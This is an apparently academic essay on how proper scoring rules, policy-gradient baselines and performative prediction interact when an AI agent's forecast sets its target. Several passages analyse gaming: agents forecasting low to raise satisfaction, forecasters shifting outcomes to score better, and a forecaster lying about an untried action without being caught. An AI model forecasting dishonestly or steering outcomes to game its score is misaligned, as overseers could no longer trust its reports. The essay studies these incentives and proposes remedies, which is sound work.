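Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained an open-weight language model on 7,076 questions about news events, using five proper scoring rules in separate runs. On 965 new questions, training on the Brier score reduced the model's average penalty from 0.186 to 0.165. Training on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result produced the best-calibrated forecasts, with an average error of 4 percentage points instead of 11, while one of the other rules left this error at almost 10 points. So proper scoring rules that create the same incentive in theory can produce noticeably different forecasters, although the main comparison used only one training run for each rule.

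The model in this experiment had no stake in the events. If an agent's forecast is also its target, a scoring rule only offsets the incentive to forecast low. Suppose the agent's reward is

(x − f) − k(f − x)²,

where x is the outcome, f is the forecast and k is the weight on accuracy. The best forecast is then 1/(2k) below the average outcome. That is 5 units too low if k is 0.1 and half a unit too low if k is 1. No finite weight removes the bias completely.

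The designer can avoid this conflict by training a separate forecaster and rewarding it only for accuracy. The agent's reward is then the outcome minus the forecaster's prediction, so the agent gains nothing by stating a low expectation. It may still be able to mislead the forecaster through its own record. If the forecast affects how hard the agent works, the forecaster can also influence the result it is predicting.

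### Holding the forecast fixed during training

Many reinforcement learning methods already subtract an estimate of the expected reward, called a baseline, from the reward. These methods adjust an agent's parameters along the policy gradient, the direction that raises its average reward. Suppose an agent chooses between action A, worth 10, and action B, worth 8. Moving one percentage point of probability from B to A raises the average reward by 0.02. Subtracting the same forecast b from both rewards doesn't change this increase, because (10 − b) − (8 − b) is still 2.

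The general proof is short. Let π(a) be the probability of action a, and let ∇ stand for the effect of a small change in the agent's parameters. The baseline contributes

Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) · b = b · Σ ∇π(a) = b · ∇1 = 0.

The first step uses π(a)∇log π(a) = ∇π(a). The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1, so raising one action's probability lowers the others by the same total. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that a baseline should not change what the agent is optimising.

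A baseline does make training less noisy. In the example, if both actions are equally likely and the agent tries one at a time, the estimated gradient without a baseline is 20 when it tries A and −16 when it tries B, which averages to 2. With a baseline of 9, the estimate is 2 for either action.

So if the forecast stays fixed while training compares actions, a reward of outcome minus forecast pushes the agent towards better outcomes, not lower forecasts. KTO also treats its moving reference point as a constant. But the proof takes the baseline b outside the sum, which is possible only if b is the same for every action. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) explains that a baseline that depends on the action can bias the gradient. If action A has a forecast of 10 and an outcome of 10, and action B has a forecast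 of 5 and an outcome of 8, their rewards are 0 and 3, so training favours B even though A has the better outcome. A language model that writes its own forecast as part of its answer could create this problem.

Small departures from independence can be harmless. Some methods for training language models sample several answers to the same question and use their average reward as the baseline. This baseline depends on the answer being scored, because the average includes that answer's reward. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that, for a group of G answers, including it only multiplies the gradient by (G − 1)/G, compared with a baseline that leaves it out. *Le Critique* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for more complex baselines, which is that any additional information they use is independent of the model's next token, given the text so far.

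Turtel and colleagues subtract a group average but, unlike some other methods, do not divide by the group's standard deviation. Dividing would make the size of each training update depend on the particular forecasts in the group and could weaken the link to the scoring rule.

Loss aversion also breaks the proof, because the forecast is then no longer just subtracted from the outcome. Suppose the agent can get 10 for certain or take an equal chance of 0 and 22, and losses count three times as much as gains. If the forecast is fixed at 0, the gamble is better, with an average score of 11 compared with 10 for the sure outcome. If the forecast is fixed at 10, the sure outcome is better, with a score of 0 compared with an average of −9 for the gamble. The forecast therefore changes which action training favours, even though training still does not reward the agent for changing the forecast.

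### Selection can restore the incentive

Suppose developers train many agents with fixed forecasts and then keep those with the highest satisfaction. An agent that achieves 8 against a forecast of 5 would be chosen over one that forecasts and achieves 10, even though no training step rewarded a low forecast.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this effect in a different setting. In one test, cooperating lowered an agent's immediate reward by half a point and raised its next reward by one point. Agents trained to maximize only the immediate reward learned not to cooperate, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst-performing fifth of the agents with copies of agents from the best-performing fifth. With large populations, agents often learned to cooperate. This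 could happen even when selection followed every step, because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, which raises its current reward.

Krueger and colleagues reduced the effect by moving agents between copies of the environment, so that each agent's investment benefited another. This worked in their simple tests but not in a simulation of news recommendations, where selection made users' interests change faster. For forecasts, developers have a simpler safeguard. They can select by outcomes and ignore satisfaction, as Dubey and colleagues did.

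*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways around a fixed forecast besides selection. A model may search for the prediction with the best expected score, or it may learn from historical data and then behave differently once it can affect events.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default may charge her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such a prediction performative because it influences the outcome it describes. A forecast that sets an agent's target is performative whenever the target affects the agent's effort.

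Suppose an agent's chance of finishing a task is 30 percent plus half of the forecast chance, because a higher forecast makes it try harder. The only accurate forecast is 60 percent. But the average Brier penalty is now

(p − q(p))² + q(p)(1 − q(p)),

where q(p) is the true chance after a forecast of p. The second part depends on the forecast too, so a forecaster can improve its score by making the result more predictable:

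| Forecast | True chance | Penalty for inaccuracy | Penalty for unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The best-scoring forecast is 100 percent, although the agent then succeeds only 80 percent of the time. If the chance of success were 20 percent plus half of the forecast, the accurate forecast would be 40 percent, but the best-scoring one would be 0. So a separate forecaster with no interest in the agent's satisfaction could still set the agent's target too high or too low.

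Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this is usual. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it lies at an extreme. If an event has two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, a designer can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired, but the rule must penalise the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proposes a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a two-outcome model with audits.

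### Stable and optimal predictions

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two standards for a performative prediction. Write L(θ′|θ) for the average error of model θ′ on the data that result from using model θ. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it has produced, and performatively optimal if no other model would do better on the data that the other model would produce. These conditions have the same form as personal equilibrium (PE) and choice-acclimating personal equilibrium (CPE):

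- Stability requires L(θ|θ) ≤ L(θ′|θ), and PE requires U(F|F) ≥ U(F′|F).
- Optimality requires L(θ|θ) ≤ L(θ′|θ′), and CPE requires U(F|F) ≥ U(F′|F′).

The theories are parallel in structure but not equivalent. PE compares actions while holding an expectation fixed, whereas stability compares predictions while holding the world's response fixed. An agent in a CPE always has accurate expectations, but a performatively optimal forecast can be false, like the 100 percent forecast in the table.

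Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a stable forecast is accurate. In the example, a designer could reach one by repeatedly replacing the forecast with the success rate it produced. Starting from 20 percent, the forecast moves to 40, 50 and 55 percent and approaches 60. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges like this if the error function is suitably smooth and curved and outcomes do not respond too strongly to the forecast. If the true chance were always 100 percent minus the forecast, retraining from 20 percent would keep alternating between 80 and 20. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the convergence result to any online algorithm whose average regret approaches zero over time.

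The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that stability is also easier to certify than optimality. A designer can check stability with data from the current model, but checking optimality requires data that other models would have produced.

But a stable forecast can still lead to a bad outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose forecast affects the chance of a bank run, so that a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent would prove accurate if published. In their formula, repeated retraining moves any forecast below 60 percent to 10 percent and any forecast above 60 percent to 90 percent. An agent could likewise settle on a low forecast that proves correct because it makes the agent give up. Like the shopper with several personal equilibria, the agent would be honest at each accurate forecast but much better off at some than at others.

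### Conditional and competing forecasts

If a forecast affects the outcome only through somebody's decision, the forecaster can predict what would happen under each possible decision. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that these forecasts can be accurate, but that ordinary scoring rules still do not ensure honesty. In their example, one action succeeds 50 percent of the time and another 25 percent, and a decision-maker takes the one with the higher forecast chance of success. An honest forecaster leads her to the first action and receives an average Brier penalty of 0.25. A forecaster who falsely gives the first action a 20 percent chance leads her to the second and receives a penalty of only 0.19, and nobody discovers the lie because she never tries the first action.

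One of their remedies is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the decision turns out and slightly for accuracy. It works if the designer can specify what counts as a good result and knows the smallest difference in value between any two actions. Hudson's alternative needs no such measure of value. Several forecasters compete, and each receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. Making the result more predictable helps them all equally, so none gains an advantage. In Hudson's experiments in a toy environment, this training could eliminate manipulation that a model had already learned. The main proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities.

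The other remedy that Boeken and colleagues propose applies directly to a forecast that sets an agent's target. The designer estimates the penalty for unpredictability and subtracts it, leaving only the penalty for inaccuracy. In the earlier example, a forecast of 100 percent would then receive a penalty of 0.04 and a forecast of 60 percent would receive none. If several forecasts were accurate, all would have a penalty of zero, so the forecaster would have no reason to steer the agent towards one rather than another. For a success-or-failure task, the estimate requires at least two independent results under the same forecast, so the method does not work for a task that the agent attempts only once.
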